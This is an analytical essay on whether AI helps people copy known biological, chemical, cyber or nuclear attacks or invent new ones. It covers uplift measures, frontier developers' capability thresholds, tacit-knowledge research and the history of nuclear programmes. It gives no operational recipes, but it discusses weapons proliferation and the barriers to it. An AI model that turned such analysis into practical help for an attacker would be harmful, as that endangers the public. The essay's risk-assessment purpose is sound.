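# Does AI help people copy known dangerous technical work, or invent new kinds?

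## What counts as replicating and what as originating

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer technical questions and increasingly do technical work on their own. A biologist can use one to plan an experiment, and a programmer can have one repair a large piece of software. They could also help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into a hospital's network, so AI developers and governments have tried to find out how much they would help such a person.

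AI could help people with little skill repeat attacks that others have already worked out, or it could help someone produce an attack that nobody has worked out before. A phrase like "AI could help make bioweapons" covers both, but even good evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

### Following a recipe, changing it, inventing a dish

To replicate is to achieve a harmful result that others have achieved before, by a route that is at least partly documented. A harmless analogy is someone making their first soufflé from a recipe. It may be the hardest thing they have ever attempted, but it is still replication because the result is new only to them, not to the world. The documentation may also be incomplete. A recipe with the instruction to fold in the egg whites "gently" leaves out how gently, which is a small case of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have not written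 down or cannot.

Adapting means changing a known method to fit new conditions or a new target. If a cook's oven runs hot or the kitchen is at 3,000 metres, the recipe fails as printed, and the cook needs some idea of why each step is there to adjust it. Adaptations range from turning the oven down ten degrees, which is barely more than replicating, to remaking a soufflé without eggs, which is close to inventing.

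Originating means producing a harmful capability that has no working precedent. The capability has to be built and has to work, so a list of ideas for new weapons does not count.

Software cases are the hardest to classify. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Finding one and building a working attack on it counts as originating, because the attack has no precedent. But many zero-days belong to families of mistakes that programmers have known for decades, so the attack is new but the technique is old. Inventing a whole new class of attack would be much more original. A result reported as "novel" could be either kind.

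### Two gaps

Skill and novelty vary separately, so together they make a grid. Here, a novice has no practical training in the field, and an expert has advanced training and working experience in it.

| | Known task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | A beginner follows the soufflé recipe | A beginner invents a dish |
| Expert | A chef follows the soufflé recipe | A chef invents a dish |

The rows show skill, from unskilled to competent, and the columns show novelty, from known to new, with adapting somewhere in the middle.

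Closing the skill gap means passing on an ability that somebody already has, and the question is whether an AI can do this as well as a teacher or a few years in a laboratory would. The novelty gap concerns knowledge or abilities that nobody has yet, so a person or an AI has to search for them and test ideas, most of which will fail. A model could teach very well and be useless at discovery. Another might give a chemist excellent new ideas but do nothing for someone with no laboratory experience.

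This limits what any one piece of evidence can show. If beginners complete a standard laboratory task more often with a chatbot than without, the result concerns only the skill gap, however large the effect. If an expert makes a discovery with AI, the discovery crosses the novelty gap, but it doesn't show whether a beginner would have made any progress with the same tool.

*AI and Biorisk*, a 2023 explainer by Batalis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts biological risks in nearly this way, by the user's scientific knowledge and the novelty of the threat. Batalis judged that untrained people, with or without AI, are more likely to produce a known pathogen or toxin than a new or modified one, because information about known agents is easy to find, while new ones require a deeper understanding of biology and experimental work. Chatbots fit the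 same pattern because their training text describes what already exists. Trained scientists do not need AI to produce known agents. For these scientists, Batalis saw more potential in biological design tools, which are specialised AI programs that predict or generate biological molecules and systems.

That judgement rests on analysis, not experiment, and covers only the tools of autumn 2023. One part was always likely to become outdated, because it depended on design tools requiring both scientific and programming expertise, which then kept beginners out of the right-hand column of the grid. Batalis pointed out that a chatbot could remove this barrier by turning a plain request into a run of the design tool, and the output into plain instructions. She found chatbots used this way promising on some tasks but not yet mature.

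### Three hypotheses

Three hypotheses about AI fit the grid, and they predict different evidence.

Under the copying hypothesis, AI helps novices carry out known attacks but doesn't help experts or lead to new kinds of attack. If so, novices should perform better in trials when they use AI, models should do well on problems with published solutions and badly on problems without them, and recorded misuse should consist of known attacks by less skilled people.

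The expert hypothesis is that AI helps experts make new discoveries they would not have made alone. If this is right, we would expect to see discoveries in which a specialist chose the problem, rejected the bad suggestions and recognised the good one. A beginner using the same model should discover little, because beginners cannot tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

The autonomy hypothesis is that AI originates by itself when a user simply asks. The evidence for this would be new, working results that a model produced when given only the goal. If the hypothesis holds, the user's skill stops mattering, and novices begin to complete new tasks, which has historically been the emptiest cell of the grid.

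All three hypotheses are compatible with novices improving at known tasks. Failure on new tasks would single out the copying hypothesis, but failure is harder to establish than success because a better prompt or next year's model might succeed.

The answer may also differ between fields. In computer security, a model's output is often the finished product, and if the code fails to get in, the model can try again within seconds. Batalis stresses that a biological design is a digital prediction that harms nobody until someone physically produces it. So AI might originate attacks on software unaided while still depending on trained people in biology.

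### Why defenders care about the difference

Most defences are based on threats that are already known. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. Vaccine developers need a pathogen to vaccinate against. Software companies patch a flaw once somebody has told them about it, and the detection rules in security products largely match traces left by earlier attacks. Someone who copies a known attack faces all these defences, at least where defenders have kept up, but few of them apply to a new attack until defenders have had time to respond. That may take days for an urgent software patch. For COVID-19, it took most of a year to get from the new virus to the first authorised vaccines.

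OpenAI uses similar reasoning in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The company says the worst novel biological agents could cause millions of deaths, and that society would have few safeguards against them. It considers novel cyber operations generally the most serious cyber threat because they are unpredictable and scarce.

Copying can be as serious a problem as invention. Smallpox and the influenza of 1918 each killed tens of millions of people, and neither would be new. Defences against known threats are also not always in place, as when a hospital runs unpatched software. OpenAI itself describes how dangerous a novel agent would have to be by comparing it with known ones, the Class A agents of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

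Total danger also depends on how many people would try, how likely each is to succeed, and how much harm a success would do. Many more people have a little technical training than have world-class expertise, so a small rise in the larger group's chance of success can outweigh a big rise in the smaller group's. However, the larger group's chance does not start at zero. Batalis argues that biological harm is already possible without AI, even for non-experts. AI developers therefore need to know how much AI changes the chance of success.

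### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better people do with AI than similar people do without it. The baseline is what people could do without AI, for example with internet search alone. Researchers express uplift in three ways. Let p₁ be the share of people who succeed with AI and p₀ the share who succeed without it.

- The difference in success rates is p₁ − p₀.
- The ratio of success rates is p₁ / p₀.
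- The odds ratio is [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)], where the odds are successes divided by failures.

If 5 of 100 beginners complete a hard task with internet search and 10 of another 100 complete it with AI, the difference is 5 percentage points, the ratio is 2, and the odds ratio is (10/90) / (5/95), or about 2.1. If 40 of 100 complete an easier task without AI and 80 of 100 complete it with AI, the ratio is still 2, but the difference is 40 points and the odds ratio is (80/20) / (40/60), or 6.

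AI doubles the success rate on both tasks, but the easier one has eight times as many additional successes. AI users are twice as likely to succeed, not six times as likely, even where the odds ratio is 6. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates only when success is rare. For judging danger, the difference between the success rates is usually the most useful of the three measures, because it converts directly into a number of extra people who succeed.

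All of these measures suit replicating better than originating, because they compare success rates and a first invention is a single event. On a task without precedent, one would expect nobody in the comparison group to succeed, and the ratio and the odds ratio would then require division by zero. The difference can still be calculated, but a single success among 100 people is a poor guide to how often further successes would occur.

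### How developers write the line down

Developers of the most advanced models have had to define the line between known and new in their safety policies, which set capability thresholds, or levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's general definitions come close to the distinction between replicating and originating. A "High" capability significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A "Critical" capability presents a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new way of causing such harm, "with no ready precedent". A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

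In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which is somewhat more than a complete beginner. It measures the help against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

A model can reach Critical in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, which is almost exactly the expert hypothesis. Or, once connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. This second route is broader than the autonomy hypothesis because the cycle may be that of "a regulated or novel biological threat", and a regulated agent is a known one. A model that only copied known work would qualify if it completed the whole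 cycle alone, so a Critical rating in biology would not show that a model had originated anything.

OpenAI draws the line differently for computer attacks. High covers automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, which may be new. Critical requires the model either to produce working zero-day attacks of every severity across many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or to devise and carry out novel attack strategies from a high-level goal. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its first model at this level, puts the zero-day test more plainly, saying that no person needs to guide each step. Both ways of reaching Critical therefore depend on the model working alone, so AI that helps an expert go far beyond what is known would trigger the biological threshold but not the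 one for computer attacks.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a related objection to the High threshold for computer attacks. AI might massively strengthen human attackers well before it automates their work, and a threshold about automation would miss that. According to the same critique, the biological High threshold is also unclear about whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Among a million people with the required background, that is the difference between 100 people and all of them. In the terms used above, OpenAI specifies a baseline but not how much uplift is required.

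The wording dates from April 2025 and was still in use in the second half of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated the Critical threshold for computer attacks almost word for word. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to develop the framework further but set no new thresholds. The biological wording also appears, as Tiers 2 and 3, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for complying with Californian and European law. Its threshold for severe harm is far lower, at a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

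Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, makes the distinction in the names of its thresholds. A model reaches the non-novel weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This threshold is close to OpenAI's High, but it explicitly includes obtaining and deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's refers only to creating the threat.

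The threshold for novel weapons is more unusual. Since Anthropic (2026) revised it in May to "better track the threat model of concern", it has depended on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. The hypothetical user is a well-resourced team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if this team could use it to take a novel weapon from design to deployment, when they would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic suggests a pool of "hundreds" of such specialists, a baseline of the best AI models of 2023, and consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

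Anthropic in effect treats the novelty gap as a skill gap at a higher level of expertise. On this view, a few hundred people could already cross it, and the danger is that a model makes their ability available to others. This makes the threshold easier to test, because evaluators can compare a model with actual specialists. A model that finds something no specialist would have found would presumably cross the threshold too, but a comparison with specialists is less suited to detecting that.

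The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* does not distinguish between replicating known work and originating new work. A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if, in reference scenarios, it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A lower level covers significant but not severe harm. The added harm is measured against a world without generative AI. The critical level for computer attacks also depends on additional expected harm.

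| Biological and chemical threshold | Who receives the help | Threat | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Known | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert | Novel | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical (alternative) | Nobody: the model works alone | Regulated or novel | None stated |
| Anthropic, non-novel | People with basic technical backgrounds | Known | None stated |
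| Anthropic, novel | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Novel | Best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Known or novel | No generative AI |

Google's approach aims at the quantity that matters most and gives full weight to catastrophic harm from copying known work. But an announcement that a model had reached the level would not show whether the danger lay in copying or in invention. The policies also measure uplift from different baselines, so a model that helps novices much more than the tools of 2021 did, but only a little more than the chatbots of 2023, shows large uplift under one policy and small uplift under another.

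None of these policies sets a separate threshold for adapting. A person who changes a documented route to suit different equipment still ends up with a known threat, so OpenAI's High and Anthropic's non-novel thresholds presumably cover the case. It is less clear which threshold applies when someone changes the threat itself. Batalis grouped modified agents with new ones. OpenAI and Anthropic do not define how different a threat must be to count as novel.

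## Why written instructions may not be enough

Known threats are at least partly documented, but finding the document and having a chatbot explain it may not be enough to close the skill gap. The main reason for doubt is tacit knowledge, an idea from philosophy and the sociology of science that is decades older than chatbots.

### What a cyclist can't explain

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." He started from everyday skills such as riding a bicycle. People who can ride usually can't say how they keep their balance, and they may ride well even if their theory about it is entirely wrong.

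In his explanation, cyclists focus on where they are going and rely on many small muscular adjustments to get there. They know those adjustments only through their combined effect, and focusing on them directly spoils the performance, much as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball.

Polanyi thought that expert judgement works the same way. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but he considered this knowledge useless until they learned to apply it to patients. An experienced doctor recognises a disease roughly the way everyone recognises a face, from features the doctor could only partly list.

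Polanyi accepted that people teach skills and that a researcher with a film camera could write down the cyclist's movements. But he argued that a pupil who has learned the separate movements must still discover the knack of combining them, and that any instruction leaves something for the pupil to work out. So good instructions help, and better ones presumably help more, but the pupil has to learn the rest through practice. Polanyi's argument doesn't show how much of a particular task must be learned this way, which is the central question for weapons.

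### Building a laser from the journals

Harry Collins, a sociologist, found a case in which written instructions left out a lot. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser. The equipment was inexpensive, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later interviewed people at the North American laboratories that had passed on the technique.

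In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. These were professional physicists with journal articles, preprints and internal reports to work from. Apart from the inventors, every laboratory in the study that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins traced, four involved a person moving between laboratories for some time, and the rest relied on visits and telephone calls. People twice tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

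The written sources fell short partly because of secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. The sources also left out details that nobody had realised were important. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that people working from the circuit diagram naturally put one big, heavy component on the bench, which made a wire too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the component up. Some guidance was also stricter than necessary. One laboratory couldn't machine its electrodes to the precision it thought it needed, while an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail without trouble.

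Collins did not claim that building the laser from published sources was impossible, and he warned that he had probably picked an unusually favourable case. The field was so new that few builders could have learned its tricks as students. He later found a second example. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals, and Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, blamed missing tacit knowledge for at least some of the delay.

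In both cases the copiers eventually succeeded. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article on nuclear weapons, Dennis similarly concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but it causes more early failures, higher costs and delay. Dennis also pointed out that a technique can stop depending on tacit knowledge. PCR, a standard method for copying DNA, once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine and learn to use it.

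### Which kinds could an AI supply?

Collins eventually decided that he had been mixing up three kinds of tacit knowledge, which he calls relational, somatic and collective in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Relational knowledge is unwritten only because someone is keeping it secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to be told. Much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind. Somatic knowledge is in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living in one. Chicago Reference's summary of his book gives the rules of language and the ability to cycle through traffic as examples. Collins thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but not, as far as anyone can foresee, collective knowledge.

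Revill and Jefferson applied the idea to biological weapons in 2014, using a similar division of tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and communal kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, so it largely matches Collins's relational kind. Communal knowledge is spread across people who work together. It is narrower than Collins's collective kind because a team can have it even if the rest of society doesn't.

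A text-based AI is most likely to help with weak knowledge. Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer questions, and its training data may include the one obscure page that mentions the trick. If no page mentions it, the model has to derive it from theory, and the user has to describe the set-up well enough to make that possible. A physicist who didn't think to mention where the heavy component stood might have got no further with a chatbot.

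Revill and Jefferson argued, long before ChatGPT, that information technology had already eroded some tacit knowledge. Harvard's Belfer Center now says language models can substitute for formerly tacit knowledge. Both are arguments, but Brent and McKelvey (2025) come closer to a test in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They questioned three AI models from 2024 about a virology task relevant to weapons and judged the guidance accurate. This is evidence that models can put a good deal of know-how into words. But no novice tried to follow the guidance in a laboratory, so the study doesn't measure Polanyi's gap.

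Somatic knowledge, or physical skill, is harder for a text-based AI to teach, because people can't learn to balance just by reading a correct explanation. Olvera makes this argument about laboratory work in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI. She says people learn that work from mentors and through muscle memory. An AI that can read images might do better by watching and correcting the user as a coach would.

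The few tests of this are too old to settle much. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues first let volunteers at Los Alamos National Laboratory use a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to typed questions and a reasoning model, o1. *LabRobFail* (2026) includes results for four small image-reading models that had to spot mistakes by laboratory robots. They were 47% to 60% accurate at detecting failures and 31% to 42% accurate at classifying them. All four are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a leading model could see through a phone camera today.

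A robot could remove the need for a person with lab skills. *LabVLA*, a June 2026 paper on AI control of laboratory robots, calls the gap between its test results and a system one would trust with a real experiment "substantial". According to the paper, a person still has to do the lab work by hand for now.

Another advantage of AI is that a novice could ask it for help at every step. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, warns that people who finish a task under guidance may not have learned it, and recommends testing them later without the glasses. That is the right standard for a school, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once, and still has the AI, doesn't have to retain the skill.

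The Los Alamos pilot also tested whether AI could help people with no laboratory experience complete a common, harmless task. Three of five volunteers with AI and internet access completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of five with the internet alone. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers also helped volunteers who got stuck. A much larger trial, with 153 novices, found no significant difference in completing a core set of tasks.

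There are only arguments about whether AI can supply communal knowledge. A model trained on many disciplines can answer questions that would otherwise need several specialists, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their expertise. But if a team never records how it has learned to work together, that knowledge isn't in any training text. Language models do, however, pose a problem for Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. They write fluently although nobody has spelled out the rules of language for them, so a machine may be able to learn from examples even what people can't put into words.

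### Is "tacit knowledge" one barrier or several?

In October 2026, scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argued that the debate relies on too broad a term. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, argues that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before. Grouping these skills together makes them look like one high barrier, when a novice may need only the easier ones. The paper proposes ranking skills by how hard they are to acquire.

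| Skill | SecureBio's estimate of learning time |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures with documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a protocol to equipment or local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest path to biological misuse doesn't require it. As evidence that the basic skills are easy to learn, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM biological engineering competition each year, and teenagers who have edited bacteria at home.

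The distinction is a good one, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Students in teaching laboratories learn next to people who already have the skill, the same kind of contact that Collins's laser builders needed. The home laboratories are more relevant, but there is no count of the people who tried and gave up. The learning times are estimates by experienced biologists, who say they have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. The number of people who can do basic bench work also doesn't show that such work is enough to cause a disaster.

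Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks that analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of tips that better tools could put into words. Her paper *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes tacit knowledge as held by individuals, by teams, and in the way an organisation arranges its work. She considers all of it necessary, and no one person can have all of it. Producing a weapon also takes many stages after making the agent, each needing different skills. She adds that a novice won't recognise wrong advice from an AI.

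Her historical evidence is about large organisations, such as Soviet production sites that had full protocols and still needed the original scientists to come and help. It is less clear how much of it applies to a task that one trained person normally does alone. The laser study partly supports her. People with "all the particulars" failed, but most of the successful transfers needed only visits and calls, not the long side-by-side work she describes for passing on personal skills. However, the people making those calls were already physicists.

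How easily a novice can spot bad advice depends on the mistake. If they are told to press a red button that the machine doesn't have, the mistake is obvious. A plausible wrong quantity is much harder to notice, but if the task has a clear check at the end of each stage, the novice will at least find out that something went wrong.

The disagreement is mostly about the fourth row of the table. SecureBio's argument works if someone copying known work can stay within the first three rows. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that nobody can, because water, equipment and local expertise differ from place to place, so every protocol has to change when it is used somewhere new. In her view, replicating therefore always involves some adapting, and even people who only want to copy need skills that take months or years to learn. She is probably right about new techniques that are hard to get working, such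 as building a TEA laser in 1971. SecureBio's view looks stronger for techniques that companies have since turned into machines and standard products, such as PCR.

### What inventors need that copiers don't

People who copy known work start out knowing that the goal is achievable and what success looks like, two advantages that are easy to overlook. The Canadian inventors of the TEA laser had to persist despite written and spoken assurances that it couldn't possibly work, while everyone after them knew that it could. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so builders could easily tell whether a copy worked.

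Collins discovered how much this second point matters when he tried to repeat his study with physicists building gravitational-wave detectors in the early 1970s. The physicists disagreed about whether a good detector should be detecting anything yet, so neither he nor they could tell which detectors worked. An originator can easily end up in the same position, with an ambiguous result and no working example to compare it with.

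Before that, an originator has to choose what to try, which Polanyi also regarded as tacit knowledge. He wrote that scientists must be able to tell good problems from bad ones and to sense that they are getting closer to a solution they can't yet describe. When an attempt fails, an originator can't telephone a laboratory that has already solved the problem, as a copier can. One of the TEA laser's developers had four theories of how the improved version worked, and they contradicted each other. The improvement came from an attempt to fix something else.

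If this account is right, AI trained on human writing should help most when the missing knowledge exists but is hard to find, as it is for someone copying known work. It should help less with physical skills, and least with judgements that nobody has ever made. This is close to the copying hypothesis, but it is also compatible with the expert hypothesis, because an expert can supply the judgement and use the AI for everything else.

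This argument is weaker when applied to machines, though. Polanyi and Collins were describing how people acquire knowledge they can't put into words, mainly through practice. An AI can also practise if it gets quick and reliable feedback, as it often does in software, and after thousands of attempts it may need much less of a scientist's sense of what to try. Laboratory experiments are far slower, so the theory gives a much better reason to expect AI to struggle to invent new kinds of work in biology than in software.

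## What past weapons programmes and terrorist groups show

Since 1945, several governments have tried to build a nuclear bomb after another country had already built one, some of them with stolen or donated designs. Governments and at least one religious cult have also tried to make biological weapons. Nearly all of them were copying known weapons, and most had money and plenty of written information. Their experience is the closest thing to a historical test of how far a weapons programme can get with good instructions.

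### Copying the atomic bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made the classic argument that instructions aren't enough. They argued that nuclear weapons depend so much on tacit knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability to make them. Their evidence came from the wartime history of the Los Alamos laboratory, interviews with almost fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, and the record of later nuclear programmes.

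Wartime Los Alamos had to invent a weapon that nobody had built before. Most of the physics was in place by early 1943, but the founders badly underestimated the rest of the work. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join because designing the bomb would be "easy and obvious" once the nuclear material was available. The first staffing plan had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

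The interviews covered modern weapons design, which by the 1980s relied on computer programs of up to a million lines. Designers still considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion's measured yield came within 25% of it. They said they filled the gap with judgement, which a new designer needed at least five years to acquire. One had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook and failed. The interviewees estimated that the United States had only 50 to 70 fully experienced designers in the late 1980s.

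Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress their own judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this, but pointed out that laboratory staff who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of judgement either. A bigger problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with small margins for error. A country making its first, much simpler bomb would probably need less of this judgement.

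The later programmes are better evidence on that point.

| Country | What it started from | Did it try to copy? | Start of programme to first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Published physics | No | 1942–1945 |
| Soviet Union | A spy's detailed description of the American bomb | Yes | 1945–1949 |
| Britain | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | Yes | 1947–1952 |
| France | Some scientists who had worked on nuclear materials, but not on weapons design | No sign of it | 1955–1960 |
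| China | Soviet training and fragments of design data | No sign of it | About 1955–1964 |

The Soviet team had about the best instructions a copier could get. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had helped to design the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and a detailed description. The team was already working on its own design but decided that a copy would be safer. The copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. According to Khariton, Soviet scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. They may have done some of this to check the stolen papers, which could have been planted.

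Dennis points out that Britain had Fuchs himself. He and his former Los Alamos colleagues wrote a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Britain still took five years to build a bomb. Its scientists hadn't worked on every part of the American project, and they often knew what a finished component should be like but not how to make it. They also changed the design twice, the first time because of a safety concern. The project set out to copy the American design but ended up adapting it, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that copying in a new place always requires some changes.

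The British case is the nearest historical equivalent to having a very knowledgeable chatbot. The team could consult people who had worked on the original, and the job was still long and difficult. Those people may have saved Britain years, but we can't tell, because Britain had no second programme that went without their help.

It is also hard to say how much of the delay came from missing know-how. Every country in the table had to produce its own nuclear material, which was a huge industrial project, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say they can't tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Britain was short of resources too, and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff. The dates don't show how many years tacit knowledge would have saved, but they are strong evidence against the idea that the remaining work is easy once you have the plans.

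Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a useful comparison because it didn't have to make its own nuclear material. When it opened in 1952, its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but few of them had designed a weapon and relations between the laboratories were poor. Livermore deliberately tried something different from Los Alamos. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first explosion was too weak to destroy the tower that held the bomb. A third test, in 1954, was less than a tenth as powerful as expected. Its first successful test was in March 1955.

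By contrast, the first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have worked, including those of France and China, which apparently developed their own designs. These successes are therefore weak evidence that copying is safer than inventing, though copying probably would have been safer for Livermore. A country that has spent years making enough material for its first bomb also has good reason to be careful with it, whereas Livermore could draw on a national stock.

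### When the equipment is for sale

Later programmes could buy much of what earlier ones had to invent. Iraq searched the open literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought a great deal of specialised equipment from Western companies. Its programme began in the mid-1970s, and by 1991 it had at least five bomb designs, none final. MacKenzie and Spinardi mainly blame this slow progress on a shortage of skilled people. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 also slowed the programme by pushing it towards a harder way of producing nuclear material.

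Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme is a purer case of copying. American officials said that China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb China had already tested, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master part of it. One official reportedly compared the design to a cookbook, since following it didn't guarantee success on the first try.

In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) found that countries that succeeded in building nuclear weapons almost never hired foreigners for significant work. They sent their own scientists abroad, often to civilian nuclear laboratories, and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. This suggests that tacit knowledge is a lower barrier for some people than for others. A team can learn much of what it needs in a neighbouring civilian field, without contact with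 bomb designers, but its members still need years of practical training.

### What "uninvention" means

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented". If every country stopped designing and making them for about two generations, the experienced people would die without training successors. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would still know that one was possible and have the documents, but would have to recreate the skills, which would be more like inventing the bomb again than copying it.

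They gave several reasons not to overstate this. A second inventor would know that the bomb works, and could learn relevant skills from civilian nuclear power. Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less for moving from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Three of the four countries that did this after the United States did it faster than the United States had.

Mackenzie and Spinardi's most worrying reservation is that a terrorist group or a government in a hurry might settle for a much cruder bomb than any national programme has wanted. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone who obtained the nuclear material could make a crude bomb with readily available equipment. Others disagreed, and Taylor later put his name to a more cautious analysis that gave greater weight to the skills a group would need. As far as anyone knows, nobody has tried to make such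 a bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device made fairly quickly, and that South Africa had to some extent taken such short cuts.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) also thought that a test ban could accidentally uninvent nuclear weapons, because designers would lose the skills needed to make them. When the United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, staff began to trust their computer programs more, especially as senior colleagues left. After testing resumed, one explosion showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extended the idea from designers' skills to the whole system behind the weapons, including its materials and institutions.

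### A bomb on paper

An American experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In 1964, the Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how hard it would be for the next country that wanted a bomb to design one. It asked two young physicists with recent PhDs to design a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. The project took three years instead of the planned one and used about three person-years of work, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2025).

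The physicists had to avoid classified information, and they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. They chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two internal critics said that a real government might care more about quick results. After the physicists' last briefing at Livermore, a weapons designer told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

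The physicists were replicating a known kind of weapon without instructions. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they had twenty years of published work on related subjects that the Los Alamos pioneers had lacked. They were new to weapons, but the Livermore scientist James Frank said they were in the top quarter of American physicists with PhDs. When asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, he suggested not.

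The experiment is good evidence that secrecy didn't protect the design from capable physicists with a library and a computer. It is much weaker evidence about building a bomb, because the physicists didn't produce nuclear material, make components or assemble anything. A supporting estimate was that the facilities for producing the material would cost $60 million and need several hundred people to run them, but this was based on the assumption that factories and workshops existed.

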